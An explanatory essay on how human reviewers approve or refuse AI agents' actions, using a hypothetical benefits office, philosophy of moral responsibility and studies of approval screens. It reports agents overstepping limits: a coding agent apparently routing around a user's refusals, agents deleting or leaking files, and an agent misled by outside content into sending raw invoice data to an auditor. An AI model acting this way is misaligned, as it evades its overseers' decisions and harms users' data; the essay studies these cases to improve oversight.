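# What people who review an AI system's actions must be told about their alternatives and their responsibility

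## What it means to review an AI system's action

In human review of an AI system's actions, a person approves, refuses or changes something the system is about to do. This practice has spread along with AI agents. An agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the term, is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. A user can still decide what to do about a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that deletes the wrong file or stops the wrong payment has already done the damage. Designers therefore have a person review some actions before the agent takes them, and the law requires this for certain uses.

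How much good a reviewer can do depends on what she knows when she decides. This includes what the action is, but also which answers she can give, what happens after each one, and who will have to explain the result if it goes wrong.

### The approval request

*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a typical review mechanism, used in the SemaClaw system for personal AI agents. When the agent tries to use a tool that needs the user's consent, the software around the agent halts and sends the user the pending step, with the tool's name, the exact inputs and some rationale. The user may approve, deny or modify the step. It runs if the user approves it, and if the user denies it, the agent receives a message saying so and can work out what to try next.

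The proposed action is the step awaiting a decision. The approval request is the message or screen that presents this action to a person, and the reviewer is the person who approves, refuses or changes the action. Much of the literature calls the reviewer an "overseer" or "oversight person". Researchers who study coding agents, which write and run software for their users, use the term "runtime permission requests". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for requests to run a command, modify a file or access an outside resource during a task.

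Most systems let the agent do the bulk of its work without review. On the scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), the agent reads logs and documentation freely, and by default it also edits files inside the user's own project without asking. It has to ask before it submits a workflow or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. Writes to the home directory are restricted because the agent's own configuration is stored there, and an unsupervised write could change the agent's permissions. In every system, someone has to decide which actions need approval, and the reviewer sees only those.

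### A benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI agent compares the income that households declare with employers' records. It finds a mismatch for one household and proposes to suspend that household's monthly payment. A caseworker sees a screen with a reference number, the words "Suspend payment: income data mismatch" and two buttons, "Approve" and "Refuse".

The household may have hidden earnings. It's also possible that an employer filed late, or that the record belongs to somebody with a similar name. The caseworker would want to know more about the facts, obviously. But suppose she had them all. She would still not know:

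- that the office could ask the household for a document, such as a recent payslip, and go on paying in the meantime;
- what a refusal leads to, since the payment might simply continue, or the file might go to a fraud team, or the agent might propose the same suspension again next week;
- whether her refusal is final, or whether a supervisor or an automatic rule can suspend the payment anyway;
- who answers for a mistake: she herself, her manager, the office, or the company that built the agent.

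The option menu is the set of responses that the reviewer can select. Hers has two entries and leaves out the payslip request, which the office could send. The fallback outcome is what happens if she refuses or does not answer. Reviewers may leave work before answering, and one system might then hold the payment open until the morning, while another might treat the unanswered request as consent. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, such as pressing "Refuse" in this case. An override is not always the better decision. If the household did hide earnings, it lets an overpayment grow, and the household may later have to repay it.

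Existing products have similar gaps. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the technical log marked the step as requiring no approval. A person can therefore choose "Needs approval" and be wrong about when she will get to decide. A user who wanted to be asked every time had no setting for that and could only block the tool entirely. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that fell under a permission policy, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave the researchers no opportunity to approve or deny anything. Michael and Roesner could only observe these closed products from outside, and companies change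 them often, so the details may well be out of date.

Refusals can be just as unclear. Salerno and colleagues interviewed software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex while debugging. After a while the requests stopped and the work went on. The participant felt that the agent had found a way around the refusals, but could not tell whether the new approach respected them. It may have, because agents are designed to look for another path after a denial, and often the user wants them to. But in the researchers' view, a plain "deny" does not distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach. The caseworker has the same problem. Her "Refuse" may mean that nobody should touch this household's money over an unexplained mismatch, but an agent that takes it to rule out only suspension might next propose halving the payment.

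### Before, during and after the action

A person can step in at other points besides approving an action in advance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as supervision of a system by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. Its examples include intervening while the system runs, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting the system's settings.

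In the benefits office, review beforehand means the caseworker approves or rejects a suspension before the household loses anything. Monitoring means she watches the agent go through a batch of files and stops it when a run of suspensions looks odd. Review afterwards means she checks last week's suspensions and restores payments that should not have stopped, which helps a household less if its rent was due in the meantime. Approval in advance is worthwhile mainly where an action is hard to undo, because every request takes up a person's time and delays the work.

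What the reviewer needs to know also depends on when the review happens. Before the agent acts, she needs a forecast of the action's effect and a list of alternatives. While it acts, she needs to see what it is doing and know how to stop it. Afterwards, she can inspect the result, and she mainly needs to know how much of it she can still reverse.

People mix these methods. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permissions and let them select several answers. 50.5% said they set limits for the agent in advance, 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring. These answers are self-reported and come from volunteers. Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code, also suggest that people mix methods. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly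 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though the interruptions alone don't establish that users were watching closely in between.

In the same study, Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers run on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made both classifications, judging each action separately without seeing the customer's wider system. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the activity. For these reasons, the 0.8% figure is not a sound estimate of how often a welfare agency's agent would take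 an irreversible action.

Since then, approving each action individually has become less common. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the product originally asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files, and the constant clicking led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, the default for several subscription plans would be an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In late October, Anthropic extended this arrangement to most of its Claude apps.

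Part of its case was that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That number is hard to interpret alone, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. But when Claude presents a plan, laying out a course of action in advance, users reject it 39% of the time. The information in a plan can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, since plans differ from commands in other ways too, such as being easier to improve on and coming up less often. Still, the difference is evidence against the idea that reviewers will approve whatever they are shown. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that run a service). If other companies follow, people will answer fewer approval requests, and a larger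 share of those will matter.

### The people involved

Four parties have a stake in an approval request. The developer builds the agent and usually designs the screen. The deploying organisation, here the benefits office, decides which work the agent gets, who reviews it and how many files that person must clear in a day. The other two are the reviewer, here a caseworker, and the people affected, here a household that may never learn that an agent made the proposal or that a caseworker approved it.

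Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent which asks its own user for approval blurs the line between user and overseer. The user pursues her own goal through the agent, but she also has to judge whether its steps are accurate, safe and appropriate, and foresee where they might lead. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, and that users currently do nearly all of it. Their position paper draws on earlier research and offers no new measurement of how the work is divided. The benefits office example supports their argument at least on the missing information, since the developer knows which responses the menu omits and the office knows what follows a refusal and whose name goes on the file, but the caseworker could hardly learn either from her screen.

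The caseworker is a user as well as a reviewer, since the agent helps her get through her queue. If she approves a bad suspension, somebody else goes without money, whereas a programmer who approves a coding agent's bad deletion often loses her own files. Much of the recent evidence on how people answer approval requests comes from programmers, so it may not carry over to reviewers who decide about strangers.

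### Two reasons for telling reviewers more

One reason to tell reviewers about their alternatives is that they would decide better. Sterz and colleagues hold that the main objective of oversight is to reduce risk, and a person can do that only if she knows, among other things, which interventions are available and what effects they would have. Such knowledge is one of their four conditions for effective oversight, along with causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. For example, a caseworker who knows that she can ask for a payslip may keep an honest household in its flat. Without this knowledge a good decision depends partly on luck, though having it does not guarantee one, because people also tend to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence themselves (automation bias).

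The other reason is fairness to the reviewer. If the suspension was wrong, somebody will ask who pressed "Approve". In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They conclude that even organisations that use human oversight mainly to improve performance must communicate responsibilities clearly, so that overseers understand the limits of their own responsibility and do not become scapegoats. The experiment did not test this recommendation. It varied how many actions participants could select and measured how responsible they felt, but it did not vary what they were told about responsibility. The argument doesn't really need an experiment, though, because it rests on the idea that nobody should have to answer for a decision whose terms she had no way of knowing.

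The two reasons often support the same disclosure, but not always. Telling the caseworker that her name will be on the file as the decision-maker gives her no evidence about the household's income, but it matters a good deal to whether her employer may fairly discipline her. Telling her about the payslip option would improve the decision even in an office where nobody was ever blamed.

Information about alternatives and responsibility can also take up too much of a reviewer's attention. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 42.1% said that they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A paragraph on liability at the top of every approval request could push the facts of the case out of view, and a caseworker who has just read that she alone will answer for the outcome might start refusing benefit suspensions that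 are plainly correct. An office could explain some of this once, in training, and use the screen for information that differs between cases. Yet disclosure doesn't always prevent harm. If the office truthfully tells the caseworker that a nightly rule will suspend a payment whatever she presses, she is better placed to object to her role, but the household still loses its money.

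## When a reviewer can fairly be held responsible

Few people would blame the caseworker for a suspension that the nightly rule would have imposed anyway, because she could not have prevented it. Another reviewer might be able to change the outcome but not know enough about her own situation.

Philosophers usually treat both control and knowledge as conditions of moral responsibility, which here means being open to praise or blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a control condition, which concerns whether a person acted freely, and an epistemic condition, which concerns whether she was aware of such things as what she was doing and what would follow from it. Sterz and colleagues apply similar conditions to people who oversee AI systems.

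### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues define each of their four conditions for effective oversight:

- Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. The caseworker has it if she can keep a payment going or restore it. What counts as enough varies. Somebody working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while somebody overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.
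- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. It can include what the system is doing, what risks and benefits there are, which means of influencing the system exist, what each intervention would lead to and which of those results is best.
- Self-control means that a person can decide for any path of action in her situation and then follow through with it. Someone who has barely slept may lack it, as may someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
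- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. A reviewer has them if she wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrules the system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly may meet the other conditions, but his oversight is not effective.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This follows from their definitions and can't be confirmed by experiment, but it matters in practice because anything that deprives a reviewer of power, knowledge or self-control makes her worse at preventing harm and gives her an excuse. By contrast, a caseworker who has all three but approves every suspension because she can't be bothered to read the files is ineffective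 and has no excuse.

The equation may oversimplify the role of knowledge, because a person may need to know more to prevent a harm than to deserve blame for it. Suppose the caseworker sees that the earnings record probably belongs to another person, but approves the suspension anyway to clear her queue. She knows enough to deserve blame, even if she doesn't know that the office could have asked for a payslip.

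Sterz and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their account. It is abstract, and words such as "sufficient" are deliberately vague because requirements differ between settings. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they don't say how much a given setting requires. They also warn against treating their definition of responsibility as a blueprint for the law, where definitions vary between fields and legal systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, overlaps with much of their account but has little that corresponds to fitting intentions.

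### An argument for disclosure

Their account supplies most of an argument for telling reviewers about their options:

1. A reviewer is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation.
2. Her decision situation includes the interventions available to her and their effects.
3. She cannot reliably discover these interventions and effects alone.
4. Therefore, whoever designs the review must supply this information if she is to be responsible for the outcome.

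Most philosophers accept some version of the claim that responsibility requires knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, blaming him seems wrong, unless he was at fault for not knowing. The entry lists four things he might have to be aware of to be responsible: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Some philosophers require only that he could have become aware of them. A reviewer who had no means of finding out about an option would fail even this weaker test, so the argument holds on either view.

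Whether a person must know about her alternatives is more controversial. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that we can properly blame someone only if she believed that alternatives were available and understood their significance. Carolina Sartorio argues instead that someone can deserve blame even if she knows she couldn't have done otherwise, as long as this knowledge doesn't interfere with her deliberation.

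Levy's view seems to fit reviewers better, because a reviewer's job is to choose between courses of action, and complaints about her work usually concern something she failed to prevent. Under David Widerker's "What should he have done?" defence, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), a person facing blame can ask what she should have done instead, and if nobody has a satisfactory answer, the blame seems inappropriate. If the office answers that the caseworker should have requested a payslip, she could reply that nobody had told her this was an option. Knowing the effects of each option matters for a similar reason. If she wrongly believes that a refusal sends the file to the fraud team, she may approve a short suspension because it looks milder.

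There is little direct evidence that reviewers can't work out their options alone. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with a total of 12 people who had experience of grading. Each group had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each. The researchers told them that university rules required a human check. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they later judged inefficient. Three of the four groups wanted to understand their responsibilities better. The task did not make clear who was responsible for what, so participants saw this differently. One thought that somebody should be responsible for the grade and that it couldn't be the AI, while another felt safer because the responsibility was shared. The study had no comparison group with clearer instructions,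 and it was more about people's roles than the options the interface gave them. It shows that people with relevant expertise can be unsure of their role, but not how common this is.

A more general reason to accept the claim is that the caseworker can learn about the household from the file, but not about her own options, which depend on software settings and office procedures. If she pressed a button to see what it did, she would be experimenting on a real household, and she might not learn the result for weeks. A long list of options doesn't solve the problem. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems shape the range of options before anyone chooses, and that people can have an illusion of meaningful choice even when they have many options. Ji's philosophical argument is about people making major decisions over their own lives, but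 reviewers also choose from options that someone else set. Some reviewers don't need to be told their options, though. A programmer who set her own agent's permissions may know them well, and a caseworker with ten years in the office may remember requesting payslips before the office used the agent.

The designer should give the reviewer the information she lacks because the designer relies on her decision and can inform her with reasonable effort. Her lack of information alone doesn't show that the designer in particular must provide it. Both conditions are usually met, because the developer chose the options she is given and the office wrote the procedures. If they don't know what a refusal will lead to, perhaps because the agent may look for another route, they can at least tell her that.

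But the office could also treat the caseworker's click as a clerical step and take responsibility for the outcome itself. That would be fair to her, but it wouldn't help the household, because an uninformed reviewer can't prevent much harm. If the office relies on her review as a safeguard, it has to inform her whether or not it intends to blame her.

### A disconnected stop button

Suppose the caseworker notices a run of suspensions that looks odd as the agent works through a batch of files. Her screen has a stop button, but a software update has disconnected it. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, meaning that it seems to let her influence the system but can't make a relevant difference. The "Refuse" button is also a pseudo-option in a workplace that ignores reviewers' decisions by default. But if "Refuse" works and leads to an hour of paperwork, the caseworker has a real option,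 though the office has made it unattractive.

If a caseworker presses the stop button and the suspensions continue, she lacked causal power, and it would be unfair to blame her for them. A caseworker who notices the odd run and doesn't bother to press the button is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which Bob sees a man being robbed and beaten outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Unknown to him, every phone in the city is out of order. Bob doesn't seem responsible for failing to call the police, since he couldn't have done so, but he may be responsible for failing to try.

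Some philosophers would still hold Bob responsible for the call not being made. In another example from the same entry, a lazy lifeguard ignores a drowning swimmer. If he had considered a rescue, a dormant fear would have paralysed him, but his laziness still seems to explain why the swimmer got no help. It is therefore safer to blame the caseworker for failing to try than for the suspensions themselves.

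Telling her that the button did not work might have led her to phone the technical team, even though it would not have fixed the button. A false belief about a control can also cause harm, because a reviewer who thinks she has stopped an agent may look away while it carries on.

### An option nobody mentioned

Suppose the caseworker can request a payslip by typing a command that appears nowhere on her screen. The command works, so she has causal power in the ordinary sense. But the philosopher Michael McKenna has proposed that an alternative bears on responsibility only if the person had control over it, it was less morally bad than what she did, and she could reasonably have considered it from her own point of view. The hidden command does not meet the third condition.

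According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the orthodox view is that knowledge and control are distinct, but some philosophers regard knowledge as part of control. If they are right, the caseworker didn't really control whether a request went out. On either view, she isn't responsible for failing to send one.

She knew that she could refuse, so if the evidence on the screen was plainly too weak for a suspension, she is still responsible for approving it. Not knowing about the hidden option excuses her more if both visible answers looked bad, for example because the household might well have been hiding earnings and a refusal would have let a large overpayment build up. In that case, one sentence on the screen about the hidden option would have given her everything she lacked, but a sentence would not have been enough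 for the caseworker whose stop button didn't work.

### A single option that she would have chosen anyway

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will intervene, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of the brain, only if Jones is about to decide differently. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, but Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did, and Frankfurt sees no reason to excuse him. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

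In a reviewer's version of the case, the screen offers only "Approve". The caseworker reads the file, concludes that the household hid earnings, and approves without wanting a "Refuse" button. On Frankfurt's view, she is as responsible for approving as she would have been if the screen had also offered "Refuse", and if she read the file carelessly, the missing button does not excuse her. He proposes a different principle, that a person is not responsible for what she did if she did it only because she could not have done otherwise. This would excuse a colleague who doubted the evidence and pressed "Approve" only because the screen offered nothing else.

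Philosophers still disagree about Frankfurt's example. One objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns the sign Black uses to predict what Jones will decide. If the sign determines the decision, critics doubt that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

The caseworker's situation is also less extreme than Jones's, since she could leave the request unanswered or complain to her manager. It is closer to John Locke's example of a man who wakes up in a locked room and gladly stays because he likes the company. He couldn't have left, but he could have protested or tried to get out. So it makes sense to hold him responsible for deciding to stay, and much less sense to hold him responsible for still being in the room. Similarly, the caseworker can be held responsible for agreeing with the suspension even if she couldn't have prevented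 it.

This distinction reconciles Frankfurt's view with that of Sterz and colleagues, who require causal power. In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer (1982) agreed with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. He and Mark Ravizza later distinguished two kinds of control with the example of a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and the instructor would have turned the car right if she hadn't. She has guidance control because she is steering, but not regulative control, because the car would have gone right anyway. Sterz and colleagues base their condition of self-control on guidance control, but they also require anyone responsible for reducing a risk to have power over it. A caseworker can therefore be responsible for a careless judgement but not for the loss that followed.

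Frankfurt's example requires a change to the argument for disclosure. Jones doesn't know that he has only one option, but his ignorance doesn't excuse him, because knowing would not have changed his choice. So for a reviewer to be responsible, the only facts she needs to know about her options are those that could have affected what she did.

However, it's often hard to know what affected a reviewer's decision. Frankfurt concedes this about a related case, in which a man is threatened but acts for his own reasons. In the benefits office, the log shows "Approved" both for the caseworker who agreed and for the colleague who approved only because there was no other option. Without a "Refuse" option, the office lacks the evidence it would need to tell them apart.

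### Objections

Sterz and colleagues explicitly don't require an overseer to know everything about her situation. She can be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers writing about responsibility also tend to set a modest standard, requiring true belief but not knowledge in the strict sense. In one of their examples, a man poisons his wife with arsenic that he bought from a notorious liar. He had poor grounds for believing that it was arsenic, so he didn't strictly know, but he is no less to blame.

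They also disagree about whether a person must foresee the exact harm or only that somebody might get hurt. On the looser view, the caseworker needn't foresee an eviction, but she does need to know that the payment continues if she refuses and that she can ask for a payslip. A reasonable test for including a piece of information is whether it could change a careful reviewer's decision. This test leaves borderline cases, and Sterz and colleagues offer no rule for settling them.

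Ignorance doesn't always excuse. John might have thrown away the booklet that explained the treadmill, or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls these "benighting acts", because people bring about their own ignorance by doing them. Most philosophers think that ignorance of this kind does not fully excuse, so a caseworker who skipped the training session on payslip requests may be responsible for not sending one. The case for disclosure still stands, because John could throw away the booklet only if somebody had given it to him, and an office that never explained payslip requests can't fault anyone for failing to learn about them.

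Philosophers disagree about how far such fault reaches. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some hold that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he was aware at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he wasn't, they look for an earlier act that explains why, and ask the same question about it. On this view, far fewer people deserve blame for what they do in ignorance than we usually suppose. Others reject this view because it excuses too many wrongdoers. An office doesn't have to settle the dispute to see that missing a compulsory one-hour session is worse than missing a line on page 60 of a manual that nobody gave the caseworker time to read.

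Finally, information may not help a reviewer who isn't paying attention. The argument is only that a reviewer needs the information to be responsible, not that having it is enough. Whether an inattentive reviewer is to blame depends on why she is inattentive. If she ignores the payslip option because she doesn't care about the household, her intentions are at fault and she remains responsible. If the office gives her more files than any normal person could concentrate on, she lacks self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, and it is unfair to hold her responsible however much information the screen showed her. Disclosure could even leave her worse off, because an office looking for someone to blame could point to the notice she had seen.

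Forgetting is harder to classify. Some philosophers think that a person must have the relevant facts consciously in mind when she acts to be responsible. Others think it is enough that she knows them, even if she isn't thinking of them at the time, because a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and gives the child the wrong food still seems to be at fault. If the second view is right, an office could make its caseworkers responsible by telling them about payslip requests once, in training. A household would still lose its money whenever a caseworker forgot, which is a reason to show the option on the screen as well.

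## What an approval request must say about the action and its effects

Suppose the office adds a third button, "Request payslip", to the caseworker's screen. She now knows about the option, but she can't compare it with the other two unless she knows what happens to the household's payment in the meantime. If the payment continues, the request costs the office at most a few weeks of overpayment. If the payment stops until the payslip arrives, the household may go without it for longer than if she had pressed "Approve".

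She has the same difficulty with "Approve" itself. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the household hid earnings. If the office can restore a wrongly stopped payment by the next morning, a 30% chance of error may be acceptable. If restoring it takes six weeks, a household without savings could lose its flat, and she should want better evidence before she approves. The evidence about the household is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from the file how long restoring the payment would take.

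### Commands and their effects

"Suspend payment" names an operation in the office's software but doesn't describe its effects, which might include stopping a housing supplement that the software pays only together with the main benefit. Requests from coding agents often leave out more, because many show only a command, the line of text that the computer will execute. A command's effects can depend on the files it runs, its settings and the folder it runs in, much of which may not appear in the line.

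Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers partly attributed 105 of the reports to how users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effects. Some reports fall into both groups.

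Long and short commands can both be uninformative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval request shows a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches for the result. The script changes only one line, so the request could have shown the old line next to the new one. A request to run a project's setup script is short and looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code the script contains.

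The collection is better evidence of how uninformative requests cause harm than of how often they do. The 31 reports make up about 11% of it, but it includes only problems that somebody noticed and published, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub, and no approvals that went well. An AI agent also drafted the labels for 190 of the collection's reports, though the researchers reviewed its work.

Some products try to screen commands automatically so the user doesn't have to, but the screening software has the same difficulty. Blocking the standard deletion command doesn't prevent deletions, because many other commands remove files, and a command on the safe list can do damage with unusual settings. Zhong and colleagues found failures of this kind in 52 reports.

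Their remedy is to describe an action by the changes it makes to files, not by its command. They built a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that lets a command run but holds its changes in a temporary area. The user then sees which files the agent created, altered, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the filesystem still held them back for the user to reject. Agents made the 8 corrections, so the result is little evidence of how well people read such a list. No filesystem can hold back an email or a bank transfer once it has gone out, so the software would have to predict the effects of those actions. The benefits office could do this fairly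 easily by listing the payments that a suspension would stop and the dates on which they are due.

Better descriptions would help only people who read them. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. In the same survey, 31.8% said they check which file the request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or the title. People probably overstate their care in surveys. Even if the answers are accurate, a request has to convey much of the information through its title and the first file it names. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they didn't expect.

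Approval requests are common enough for their content to matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. This count and Michael and Roesner's tests of five products are mainly about which mechanisms and settings exist, so they give little idea of how well companies word the requests.

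Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that proposes to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, because she may keep something she needs under a name that marks it as temporary. The agent may have no way of knowing this, and better wording in the request cannot supply that knowledge. The request can still list the files that would be deleted, so the user can recognise any she wants to keep.

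### Whether the action can be undone

Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request show whether and how the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings when she can't. People now seem to infer this from the type of action. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant permission when the agent would only read.

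Judging an action's risk by whether it reads or changes data often works, but it can mislead in both directions. Deleting a file is a minor matter if a backup exists and the user knows how to restore it. Reading a file can do permanent harm if the agent passes on a password it contains, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Among the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found harm or a demonstrated attack, 17% involved leaked secrets. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but they can't act on that caution if the request shows a command that doesn't mention the sensitive file.

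Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. In 42% of cases, the damage affected files outside the project the agent was working on. A useful request would therefore state both what the effects will be and where they will occur. If the approval also covers later actions, as "always allow" does, the request would also state how long it lasts.

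For the caseworker, "reversible" would be too vague. An office can reverse almost any suspension by paying the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. She needs to know how long a correction takes and what the household goes without until then.

### Effects that depend on earlier steps

A request can describe the next step accurately and still leave out the fact that makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Outside content misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is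 unremarkable. Sending the file breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, the proposed step alone reveals the problem, for instance because the user has ruled out the recipient. A request that prominently names the recipient can expose a local violation but not the cumulative one in the invoice case.

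One remedy would be to show the reviewer everything the agent has done so far. She would then have the evidence, but she'd have to find the two or three relevant entries and work out how they connect. Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen that makes the connection for her, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four design principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original instruction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge the action against her memory of it. The caseworker's screen might quote the office's rule that a household must have a chance to reply before a suspension.
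- Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient that the software has recorded, instead of the agent's paraphrase. If any of these change after the review, the software checks again. In the benefits office, these details would be the household, the payment, the amount and the date.
- State the combined consequence. One statement joins the pending step to the history that matters. In the invoice example, it explains that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass this material to the auditor. The caseworker might read that the agent matched the earnings record by name alone, that nobody has contacted the household, and that approval would stop Friday's payment.
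- Keep every claim checkable. Each part of the statement links to the recorded events behind it, and where the record has a gap, the screen shows a gap.

The statement does not call the action a violation. The reviewer has to compare the consequence with the instruction and decide for herself.

The facts come from software that records the agent's actual operations and tracks which files contributed to which others. If an agent reads a confidential file while writing a new one, the software treats the new file as possibly containing confidential material, even if the agent copied nothing. This cautious rule will sometimes mark harmless files as possibly confidential. The software returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and keeps "unknown" separate so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for evidence of safety.

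### An experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty volunteers used each of the four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some had as many as 12 steps. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

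The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. A more specific screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also showed the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in order of time. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them according to the four principles. Hossain and colleagues obtained these results:

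| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Participants with the ledger approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions, against 66 of 120 for those with the conventional screen. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, even with only 20 people per screen. Most of it came from adding information, but the experiment can't show which information mattered most, because the log screen introduced the user's instruction and the agent's history at the same time. The instruction alone may explain much of the gap, since neither of the simpler screens displayed it and a reviewer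 has little to judge an action against without it. A real user who gave the instruction ten minutes earlier might remember it and do better with the conventional screen than these volunteers did.

The benefit of organising the facts, beyond just showing them, is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability if the statistical model is right) ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero. The researchers also hadn't published a plan for their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. The ledger is still a reasonable choice over the log because participants decided about five seconds faster with it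 and their comprehension was, if anything, higher.

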